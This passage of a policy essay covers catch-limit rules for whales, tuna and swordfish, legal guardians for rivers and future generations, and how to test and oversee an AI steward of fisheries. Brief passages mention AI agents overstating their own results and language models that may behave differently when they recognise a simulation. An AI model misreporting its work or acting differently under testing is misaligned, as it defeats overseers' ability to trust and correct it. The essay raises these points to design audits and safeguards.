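Norway's version is thus a "60%" rule in the old test and a "72%" rule in the new one, although the formula is the same. Someone who compared only the labels might think that Norway had adopted the Commission's choice. Norway's rule also uses a percentile just above the middle, which Aldrin and colleagues consider conceptually problematic because greater uncertainty can then raise the catch. In the earlier example with possible limits centred on 100 whales, doubling the standard deviation from 20 to 40 would raise the limit slightly, from about 101 to 102, when greater uncertainty should lower it.

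Raising the percentile further barely helps whalers in the long run. Even at the 80th percentile, the population settles at 70% of carrying capacity in the new test. To let the population settle lower, Aldrin and colleagues replaced the 3 in the catch formula with a larger number. Their loosest version uses 9.3, and the population ends at 66%. In the example above, with 8,000 whales and perfect knowledge, this version would allow 389 kills instead of 125. They acknowledged that it might deplete the stock too much in six of their 33 trials, three of which had surveys that overcounted the whales.

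A companion study, Aldrin and colleagues' *Variants of the Catch Limit Algorithm* (2006), found that no version was best overall. The version that allowed for more productive whales worked best when a depleted, fast-breeding stock was recovering, but it left a slow-breeding stock significantly smaller than the other versions did. A designer who reported only the trial with the fast-breeding stock could make a risky rule look excellent.

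### Tuna and swordfish

Fisheries bodies have put similar rules into force for tuna and swordfish. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted one for Atlantic bluefin tuna in 2022. The draft put to its members that November (ICCAT, 2022) proposed that each of the two stocks have at least a 60% chance of being neither overfished nor subject to overfishing, and at most a 15% chance of falling below a limit of 40% of the spawning biomass that produces maximum sustainable yield.

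The bluefin rule averages five measures of abundance for each side of the ocean and sets the catch in proportion to the result. Below a threshold, the catch falls faster than the measured stock, so if the average drops from 1 to 0.5, the formula would cut the catch to a quarter. But the draft limited changes between three-year periods to a 20% rise or a 35% fall. After three successive maximum cuts, boats could still take 27% of the original catch. Fishermen benefit from this stability, but Kirkwood and Smith warn that such limits may stop managers from reacting fast enough when a stock declines.

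The developers also tripled the weight of three western measures to avoid a steep drop in the median catch limit during the 2030s. This change may be reasonable if the rule still passes its safety tests, but it shows that a technical weight can also determine whose catch is cut and when.

In 2024, ICCAT chose a rule for North Atlantic swordfish from four final candidates (ICCAT, *North Atlantic Swordfish Management Strategy Evaluation*). The probability targets were again 60% and 15%. Scientists tested each candidate over 30 simulated years, running 80 simulations in each of nine operating models. If the models count equally, a candidate would still meet the 15% target if up to 108 of its 720 simulated stocks fell below the limit at some point. The 15% is people's decision about how much risk to the swordfish is acceptable, although a stock that falls below the limit has not necessarily collapsed.

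The rule in ICCAT (2024) is short enough to check by hand. It starts from a base catch of 0.7562 × 12,600 = 9,528 tonnes. It then compares the latest three-year average of an abundance index with the 2017–19 average, and multiplies the base catch by one of eleven numbers.

| Index compared with 2017–19 | Multiplier | Catch limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 0.5 | 4,764 |
| 50% to 75% | 0.75 | 7,146 |
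| 75% to 115% | 1 | 9,528 |
| 155% to 165% | 1.55 | 14,769 |
| 185% or more | 1.85 | 17,627 |

The table leaves out six of the steps. The first catch limit, for 2025 to 2027, is 14,769 tonnes, so the index must have been 55–65% above its earlier level. The rule's main attraction is that the wide middle step keeps the catch steady through small changes in the index.

The formula also has a clear weakness, because it never sets the catch limit below 4,764 tonnes, even if the index drops by 90%. The whale algorithm, by contrast, closes the hunt at 54% of carrying capacity. The swordfish index also comes entirely from commercial catch and effort records, the kind of data that misled the northern cod assessors. The tests cover part of this risk, because ICCAT's operating models include different assumptions about how easily boats catch swordfish. The tests do not yet fully cover climate change,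 and under the rule scientists are due to present further results on it by 2027.

### When events leave the tested range

Both ICCAT rules include an "exceptional circumstances" clause. Scientists check each year whether something has happened that the tests did not cover. Unless they find such an event, the members adopt the catch that the formula produces. If they do find one, the members can suspend or modify the rule. A swordfish index far below anything in the simulations could be such an event, and the members would then decide whether to close the fishery.

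The clause is only useful if people agree in advance on what counts as exceptional. If the definition is too narrow, the formula stays in use under conditions that nobody simulated, and if it is too loose, members can call any unwelcome cut exceptional. For both rules, ICCAT scheduled the detailed protocol for the year after it adopted the rule, so members chose the rule before they had settled when they could set it aside. Regular reviews provide a second check, and ICCAT must review the swordfish rule by 2030 and every six years after that.

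An exceptional event can end a procedure before it starts, as happened with southern bluefin tuna. After struggling for almost a decade to agree on a catch limit, the commission responsible for the stock began developing a rule in 2002. In 2005 it adopted one that combined moderate, steady catches with a low risk of collapse. Shortly afterwards it emerged that past catches might have been much larger than reported. Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues (2010), in *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna*, explain that the commission shelved the rule and had to start again almost from the beginning. It did not adopt a replacement until 2011.

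The scientists had tested the procedure under uncertainty about the fish, the data and the models, but the simulated stocks depended on a catch history that was probably false. *Performance review of simple management procedures* likewise found that such rules are most sensitive to biases in catch data. Shelving the procedure had serious drawbacks, but it was better than setting catches with a rule whose tests no longer applied. Designers testing an AI steward should include false records in some of the simulated worlds from the start, as the whaling scientists did.

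### Testing an AI steward in the same way

The agency can test a neural network in a simulated sea as easily as a formula, since both take in survey results and return a catch limit. It can use the same operating models, faults and probability targets for either. But a network trained in simulated seas may learn their peculiarities, so an independent group should keep some of them back and use them only for the final test.

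The agency should also adopt the system as a whole. The whaling resolution forbids anyone to modify the procedure's specification without the Commission's express instruction. An equivalent condition for an AI steward would cover any change to the model, its instructions or the software that prepares its data. Even a small update needs the full set of tests, because in the simulated harvest described earlier, four lines of driving instructions changed how often language models killed animals.

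Inspection works much less well on a trained network than on a short written rule. Anyone can find the swordfish rule's minimum catch by reading eleven lines, and can see that the whale formula gives zero at every level below 54%, including levels that no trial reached. A trained network has no such lines to read, and it may behave quite differently outside the tested range. An agency can plot every possible decision on a graph when there is one input, but 20 inputs at ten levels each give 10²⁰ combinations, which is too many to plot.

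One solution is to have AI search for a good formula and then use the formula to make the decisions. For walleye, the computer-tuned rule yielded about as much fish as the neural networks did. This approach gives up any benefit that depends on more complicated decisions. Where that benefit is large, the agency could keep the network but add a biomass floor that the network cannot override. A language model needs even more caution, because it may recognise that it is in a simulation and behave differently.

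A simulation leaves out any harm that nobody thought to model. The main results for whales covered population size, catches and how much catches varied, but not how long a harpooned whale took to die. The four swordfish objectives do not cover the turtles and sharks caught on the same hooks. Once someone notices such a harm, scientists can often add it to the next round of tests. Until then, the agency has to rely on warnings from outside the formula, such as the seabird stopping rule.

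The method also depends on a believable model of the beneficiary. Scientists can simulate how many herring survive a given catch because they have decades of data on births and deaths. In a simulated poultry barn, they would have to assume how much each injury matters to a hen, and the test could not show whether that assumption was right.

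## Giving someone the power to correct the system

Surveys and simulations can show that an AI steward is doing harm, but someone has to act on that evidence. Herring, rivers and people not yet born can't do this themselves, so a guardian has to act for them.

A guardian needs a mandate that specifies whom it serves and which decisions it may challenge. It also needs independence from those who profit from the harm, information from sources other than the steward, and the power to stop or change a decision. The off-switch game roughly shows what happens when one of these is missing. In the earlier example, a plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6 to the beneficiary, and stopping it is worth 0. Suppose a guardian decides whether the plan goes ahead.

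| Guardian | Average value |
|---|---|
| Always judges the plan correctly and can stop it | 2 |
| Judges correctly 80% of the time | 1 |
| Judges correctly 60% of the time | 0 |
| Always judges correctly, but ministers ignore half of its decisions and go ahead | 0.5 |
| Approves every plan, because its employer wants them | −1 |

A guardian who is right less than 60% of the time does worse than a rule that stops every plan. If a guardian has no mandate, they never see the plan, and it goes ahead as if they had approved it.

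### Two guardians for the Whanganui River

The Māori tribes (iwi) who live along New Zealand's Whanganui River regard it as an ancestor. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled their historical claims over the river and made it a legal person. Two people hold an office called Te Pou Tupua, which acts in the river's name. The iwi nominate one and a government minister nominates the other. Both must act in the river's interests, and the country's Auditor-General audits them.

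The people who use the river sit on a separate body of up to 17 members, including councils, iwi, farming and tourism representatives, and the power company Genesis Energy. This body writes a joint strategy for the river, so the guardians don't have to bargain on behalf of the river's users.

The guardians have more control over building on the riverbed than over how much water the river has. Anyone who wants to build something like a jetty on the parts of the riverbed that the river now owns may need the guardians' consent. Nobody needs their consent to take, dam or divert the water, or to discharge waste into it, although the authority that issues permits can choose to treat the guardians as an affected party. Officials who make decisions under certain laws must take the river's legal status into account and explain in writing how they did so, but they keep their discretion. The Act also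 preserved existing permits, including those that let Genesis divert water from the headwaters to generate electricity.

A cycle bridge at Upokongaro shows how the guardians have used their power over the riverbed. The district council began construction in mid-2018. It then applied to raise the bridge by 800 millimetres and realised that the riverbed belonged to the river. According to the Whanganui Chronicle, the finished bridge sat beside the river while the council waited for permission. Whanganui District Council's *Upokongaro cycle bridge opening confirmed* (2020) says the council had to "take a step back" and get a right of way from the guardians, who were not paid for it. The guardians changed how the council made its decision, but the bridge was still installed.

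Ireland (2021), in *Legal personhood of the Whanganui Awa*, interviewed seven people whose work affects the river, including planners, tour operators and a conservation official. Many said the law had not required them to decide anything differently. But the council planner thought harder about possible damage to the river, and several people had begun to work more closely with the iwi. Ireland warned that recognising the river could become a "tick-box" exercise. The study was small and took place only four years after the Act. It covered procedures and attitudes, so it can't show whether the river is healthier.

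Simon (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *The limits of legal personhood*. He argues that under the Act, the state consults Māori but still makes the decisions, and that only representatives approved by the state can speak for the river. He wants authority over the river to return to Māori. An agency could treat an AI steward's guardian similarly, by asking for the guardian's opinion only after settling on a plan.

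### Serving officials as guardians in India

On 20 March 2017, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons. *Indian Court Recognizes Rivers as Legal Entities* (Narain, 2017) quotes the order, which named three serving officials as guardians: the director of the national programme to clean up the Ganges, the state's chief secretary and its advocate general. If a river had sued the state for allowing pollution, the last two, who are the state's most senior civil servant and its chief lawyer, would have been on both sides of the case.

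The state government soon appealed against the ruling. It asked whether flood victims could sue the guardians, as Down To Earth's *SC stays Uttarakhand HC order declaring Ganga, Yamuna living entities* reports. It also objected that the rivers flow through other states, according to Bar and Bench. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling on 7 July, after 109 days.

Morris and Peng, in *Beyond Human Values*, blame the choice of guardians, who came from the same administration that had failed to control pollution for decades. This was a serious flaw, but the ruling didn't last long enough to test it. The state's appeal relied on gaps in the order that better drafting could have filled. New Zealand's Act, for example, exempts the guardians from personal liability for what they do in good faith. The appeal is still evidence of a conflict of interest, because the government that employed two of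 the guardians asked a court to end the rivers' new status.

### Anyone as guardian in Ecuador

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature rights and lets any person, community or people go to court to defend them. Morris and Peng cite a count of at least twelve such cases between 2008 and 2016, of which the courts upheld nine. This is a high rate, but people tend to sue when they expect to win, and a judgment doesn't guarantee enforcement.

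The best-known case is Los Cedros, a protected forest where a state company and its Canadian partner had permits to explore for minerals. The local government of Cotacachi went to court on the forest's behalf. A lower court found only that the state had failed to consult people properly, and it halted mining until someone assessed the rights of nature, according to Verfassungsblog (2021). The Constitutional Court of Ecuador (2021) went further and ruled that the permits violated the forest's own rights, with seven judges in favor and two abstaining. The government had to revoke the permits, according to Inside Climate News' *Ecuador’s High Court Affirms Constitutional Protections for the Rights of Nature*. The ruling also set a binding precedent. Neither the Whanganui's guardians nor India's have stopped a project this large.

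When anyone can act as guardian, a government cannot disable the system by appointing a friendly guardian. But volunteers bear the burden and the danger. *Defensores de la naturaleza en Las Naves se oponen a la minería* (Paz Cardona, 2026) reports that people who oppose a mine in Las Naves, Ecuador, face prosecution, and that the state has sent soldiers into the area. One man takes long detours to get home and always carries a change of clothes. *El duro precio del extractivismo en Ecuador* (Ceballos, 2026) argues that an economy still based on oil and minerals puts the promises of Ecuador's constitution at risk.

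### Commissioners for future generations

Guardians for future people cannot survey their beneficiaries, so they rely even more on a written mandate. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven goals for public bodies, including a resilient environment and a healthier population. The commissioner can review how a public body pursues these goals and make recommendations, but cannot block its decisions. The body must follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to reach the same goal, and it must publish its response.

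The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway around Newport. In June 2019 the First Minister rejected the road, although a planning inspector had recommended it. He cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much her objection mattered.

Hungary created a stronger office. From 2008 its parliamentary commissioner for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, could investigate complaints, demand documents, call on authorities to halt harmful projects and take part in court cases. In 2012 a new constitution merged the office into that of a general ombudsman. A deputy now speaks for future generations but has to go through the ombudsman for most formal steps. From 2001 to 2006 Israel's parliament had a commissioner who could demand information and ask for time to examine bills, which could delay them. The parliament did not appoint a successor when his term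 ended.

In these three countries, only the office with the least power over decisions has kept its original form. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and Hungary's government was weakening many independent institutions at the time. But the cases do show that a guardian needs protection from the legislature that created it, such as a budget fixed for several years, because future people cannot vote against a government that closes their office.

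### How developers gain power

A guardian may also have too little influence over an AI steward because someone else has already decided what the system can see and do. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, argue that learned policies shift power towards developers in this way. They distinguish three kinds of power. Whoever writes the reward has the power to make a decision. Whoever decides which kinds of reward and simulation to consider has the power to set the agenda. Whoever chooses the system's states and actions has the power to shape what people take to be real, because people may stop noticing what those states and actions leave out.

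Their example is a system that sets fishing quotas. It observes the number of fish in one stock and chooses a yearly quota, and its reward is the size of the catch. It would learn a different policy if it also observed the rest of the ecosystem, or if it could close areas of sea instead of setting quotas. If a guardian objects that boats are fishing on a spawning ground, the original system can only lower the quota, because it cannot close the ground.

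Chapman and colleagues accept that fisheries models have always involved such choices, and that those who already have power usually make them. They think reinforcement learning adds to the problem because people cannot easily find out why a trained network makes the decisions it does. It may also be hard to hold anyone responsible. To win a negligence case after a stock collapsed, fishermen would have to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm. The developer could reply that the system learned its policy from experience and that nobody could have predicted it.

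The paper recommends involving affected communities when developers define the problem, using open software and data, and settling legal responsibility in advance. It warns of a possible shift of power but doesn't document one, since most such systems were only proposals in 2022. An agency can reduce the risk by writing the list of states, actions and rewards itself and showing it to the guardian before training begins, when closed areas are still easy to add.

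### Whose feedback does CAPTAIN use?

CAPTAIN is software that uses reinforcement learning to choose areas for conservation. Its reward depends on goals such as reducing the risk of extinction at low cost. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, in *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, propose adding the views of local people. Residents could compare two plans, mark hunting grounds or sacred sites on a map, or answer questions in their own words. The software would turn their answers into a score, which counts towards the reward with a weight α:

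reward = score on biological and cost targets + α × score from local people.

Local people often disagree, and a simple average may sacrifice a small group or produce a compromise that nobody likes. Silvestro and colleagues therefore prefer a max-min rule, which chooses the plan whose worst-served group fares best.

| Plan | Biological and cost score | Farmers' score | Hunters' score |
|---|---|---|---|
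| A | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 5 |

If α is 0.5, the software chooses plan A whether it ranks plans by the average of the two groups' scores or by the lower score (the max-min rule). If α is 2, it chooses plan B under the average and plan C under the max-min rule. Whoever sets α and the rule therefore has as much influence as the people who give feedback. Silvestro and colleagues suggest varying α to show what each side gains and loses, which at least makes the choice visible.

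The feedback comes from people who live near the species. The species themselves count only in the first score, which depends on targets that planners choose. A guardian could join as a third group and score each plan on the species' behalf. But the max-min rule rewards exaggeration. With α at 2, a guardian who gave plan A a score of 1 and the others 0 would get plan A, whatever the farmers wanted. Someone would have to check that all groups use the same scale.

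Three of the five researchers list the company Captain Technologies as an affiliation, so Chapman and colleagues' concern about developers applies here too. The proposal includes publishing the software openly and having neutral organisations run the workshops and analysis, which is a sensible safeguard. Nobody has yet tried the feedback method with a real community.

### Earth feedback

Morris and Peng want to go beyond human preferences with "Reinforcement Learning from Earth Feedback". They would train AI systems on five kinds of knowledge:

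- estimated safe limits for nine global processes, known as planetary boundaries
- computer models of the Earth's climate and ecosystems
- Indigenous peoples' knowledge of their lands, shared with their consent
- databases of the environmental impact of products over their whole lives
- live readings from environmental sensors

If a company asked such a system to plan production, the system would show the effects on carbon, water and wildlife alongside the profit and leave the choice to people. This would help managers, who can't weigh damage they don't know about.

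But "feedback" is a misleading word for most of this. A gauge can measure a half-metre fall in a river, but someone has to judge whether the fall is bad. A commenter on the essay asks whether the earth wants to stay the same or to change, and points out that someone has to define its values before anyone can measure success. Morris and Peng admit that nobody can combine carbon levels, extinctions and water shortages into one training signal without making value judgements.

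Suppose a new dam would prevent 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year but wipe out two species of fish. If the designer treats the loss of each species as equivalent to emitting 40,000 tonnes a year, the system recommends the dam. If the designer uses 60,000 tonnes instead, the system rejects the dam. The recommendation would depend on this weight even if the carbon and the fish were measured perfectly. The weight should therefore be set by someone whom others can challenge, and a guardian should be able to see and contest it.

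### What AI developers' principles say

Leading developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a long, unranked list of values for Claude to weigh, including the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec focus mainly on users, developers and the benefit of humanity. Google's AI principles, revised in February 2025, refer to users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights.

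"Humanity" can include people not yet born, but the word doesn't specify how much weight they get against people alive today. OpenAI's and Google's documents protect animals and ecosystems mostly to the extent that users or society care about them or laws cover them. Anthropic's wording is better for animals, although a model could follow it and still give herring almost no weight.

Each AI company writes and revises its own principles. Morris and Peng criticised an earlier set of Anthropic's principles for this reason, and contrasted this arrangement with the one in Ecuador, where outsiders can take a claim to court. An agency that builds a steward on a company's model should put its own statement of purpose in the system's instructions and test whether the system follows it. The agency should also require the developer to give notice before changing the model.

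### AI as a spokesman

An AI system could also represent the beneficiary, and the practical case for this is strong. If a river's guardians receive 1,000 permit applications a year and each takes two hours to read, the reading alone is a full-time job. An AI system could check every application against the latest surveys and draft objections before the deadline. Unlike a human guardian, it has no career that a minister could threaten. The reader who questioned Earth feedback also hopes that AI could find patterns in environmental data that people have missed, but suspects the philosophy may have to come first.

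An AI spokesman's opinions come from human writing and from whoever trained and instructed it. In the tests described earlier, models gave pigs less protection than dogs, and four lines of driving instructions made some of them kill far more animals. An operator could change the river's supposed opinion just as easily. Simon already objects that the Whanganui can speak only through people the state has approved, and an AI spokesman would add a software company to those intermediaries.

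Silvestro and colleagues face a milder version of the problem. They would use language models to play local residents while testing their software, but not as a substitute for real residents, partly because the models' training data contain little Indigenous knowledge. Researchers can at least check a simulated farmer's answers against those of real farmers, but a real river gives no answers to check against, so an error in simulating one could persist indefinitely.

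An AI system is more useful as a guardian's assistant than as the guardian. It can read, compare and draft, while a person with a legal mandate decides what to object to and is accountable for that decision. The objections should cite surveys and laws that others can check, and not be written in the first person as if a river were speaking.

### Separating the steward from its auditor

An AI steward should not evaluate its own work. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that AI agents it had tested overstated their own results. A minister who reads only a steward's annual report could not tell if the steward had done the same.

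An auditor costs little compared with the collapse of a fish stock. Auditing is useful even when the people being audited are honest, as Canadian scientists were when they overestimated the northern cod stock.

The auditor needs its own data as well as its own staff. As with indicators of animal welfare, a second check adds little if it fails for the same reasons as the first, for example because both rely on the same survey or underlying AI model. The agency should therefore pay for some surveys that the steward never sees. The auditor should send its findings to the agency, the guardian and the public at the same time. The guardian needs an auditor too, as New Zealand's law recognises.

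### Who may change a target

Canada's fisheries department lowered its own limit for northern cod, which made the stock's status look better. To prevent this, an agency can decide in advance who may change each part of the system, on what evidence and with how much notice. The rules for the herring system might look like this.

| Change | Who decides | Evidence | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause fishing for up to 60 days | The guardian alone | A survey or observer's report that shows serious harm | None |
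| Extend the pause | An independent panel, after hearing the fishermen | The auditor's report | Two weeks |
| Raise a minimum stock size | The agency, at the guardian's or auditor's request | One new survey or study | Three months |
| Lower a minimum stock size | The agency, with the guardian's consent | Two independent surveys, and the stock's status under the old and new limits | One year |
| Change the AI model, its instructions or its data software | The agency, after the auditor approves | The full set of simulations, including some the developer has not seen | Three months |
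| Change the statement of purpose | Parliament | Public hearings | One year |

Adding protection is deliberately easier than removing it. If boats catch 100 tonnes a year at a steady pace, an unnecessary 60-day pause reduces the catch by about 16 tonnes, and most of those fish are still in the sea afterwards. An unjustified cut in the minimum stock size could do damage for years before a survey revealed it. The guardian should not be able to order a second pause on the same evidence, or it could close the fishery permanently without persuading anyone.

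Notice is useful only if it comes while the plan can still change. When a public authority is considering compulsorily acquiring an interest in the Whanganui's bed, such as a right of way, the New Zealand Parliament's Act requires it to tell the guardians as soon as reasonably possible and invite them to help develop the proposal. The agency could similarly show the guardian a new limit while scientists are still choosing between models.

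The evidence should also lead to a decision. Morris and Peng describe how independent scientific panels reported to the governments that had signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The governments tightened their commitments as the evidence grew, and restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Ozone is easier to measure than the health of a sea, and few people depended on the chemicals for their living. But an agency can copy the treaty's schedule of reviews, and require itself to accept a scientific panel's advice or publish its reasons for refusing.

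These rules make some mistakes harder to fix. If the sea changes and the herring can no longer reach their minimum, the towns could lose a year's income while the agency waits to lower that minimum. An exceptional-circumstances clause could shorten the wait, as long as the panel, not the agency, decides when it applies. The guardian might also be too cautious and refuse consent, so the fishermen need a right to appeal to a court. The judges would then have to decide what is good for the herring, and would need evidence from someone other than the guardian and the fishermen.
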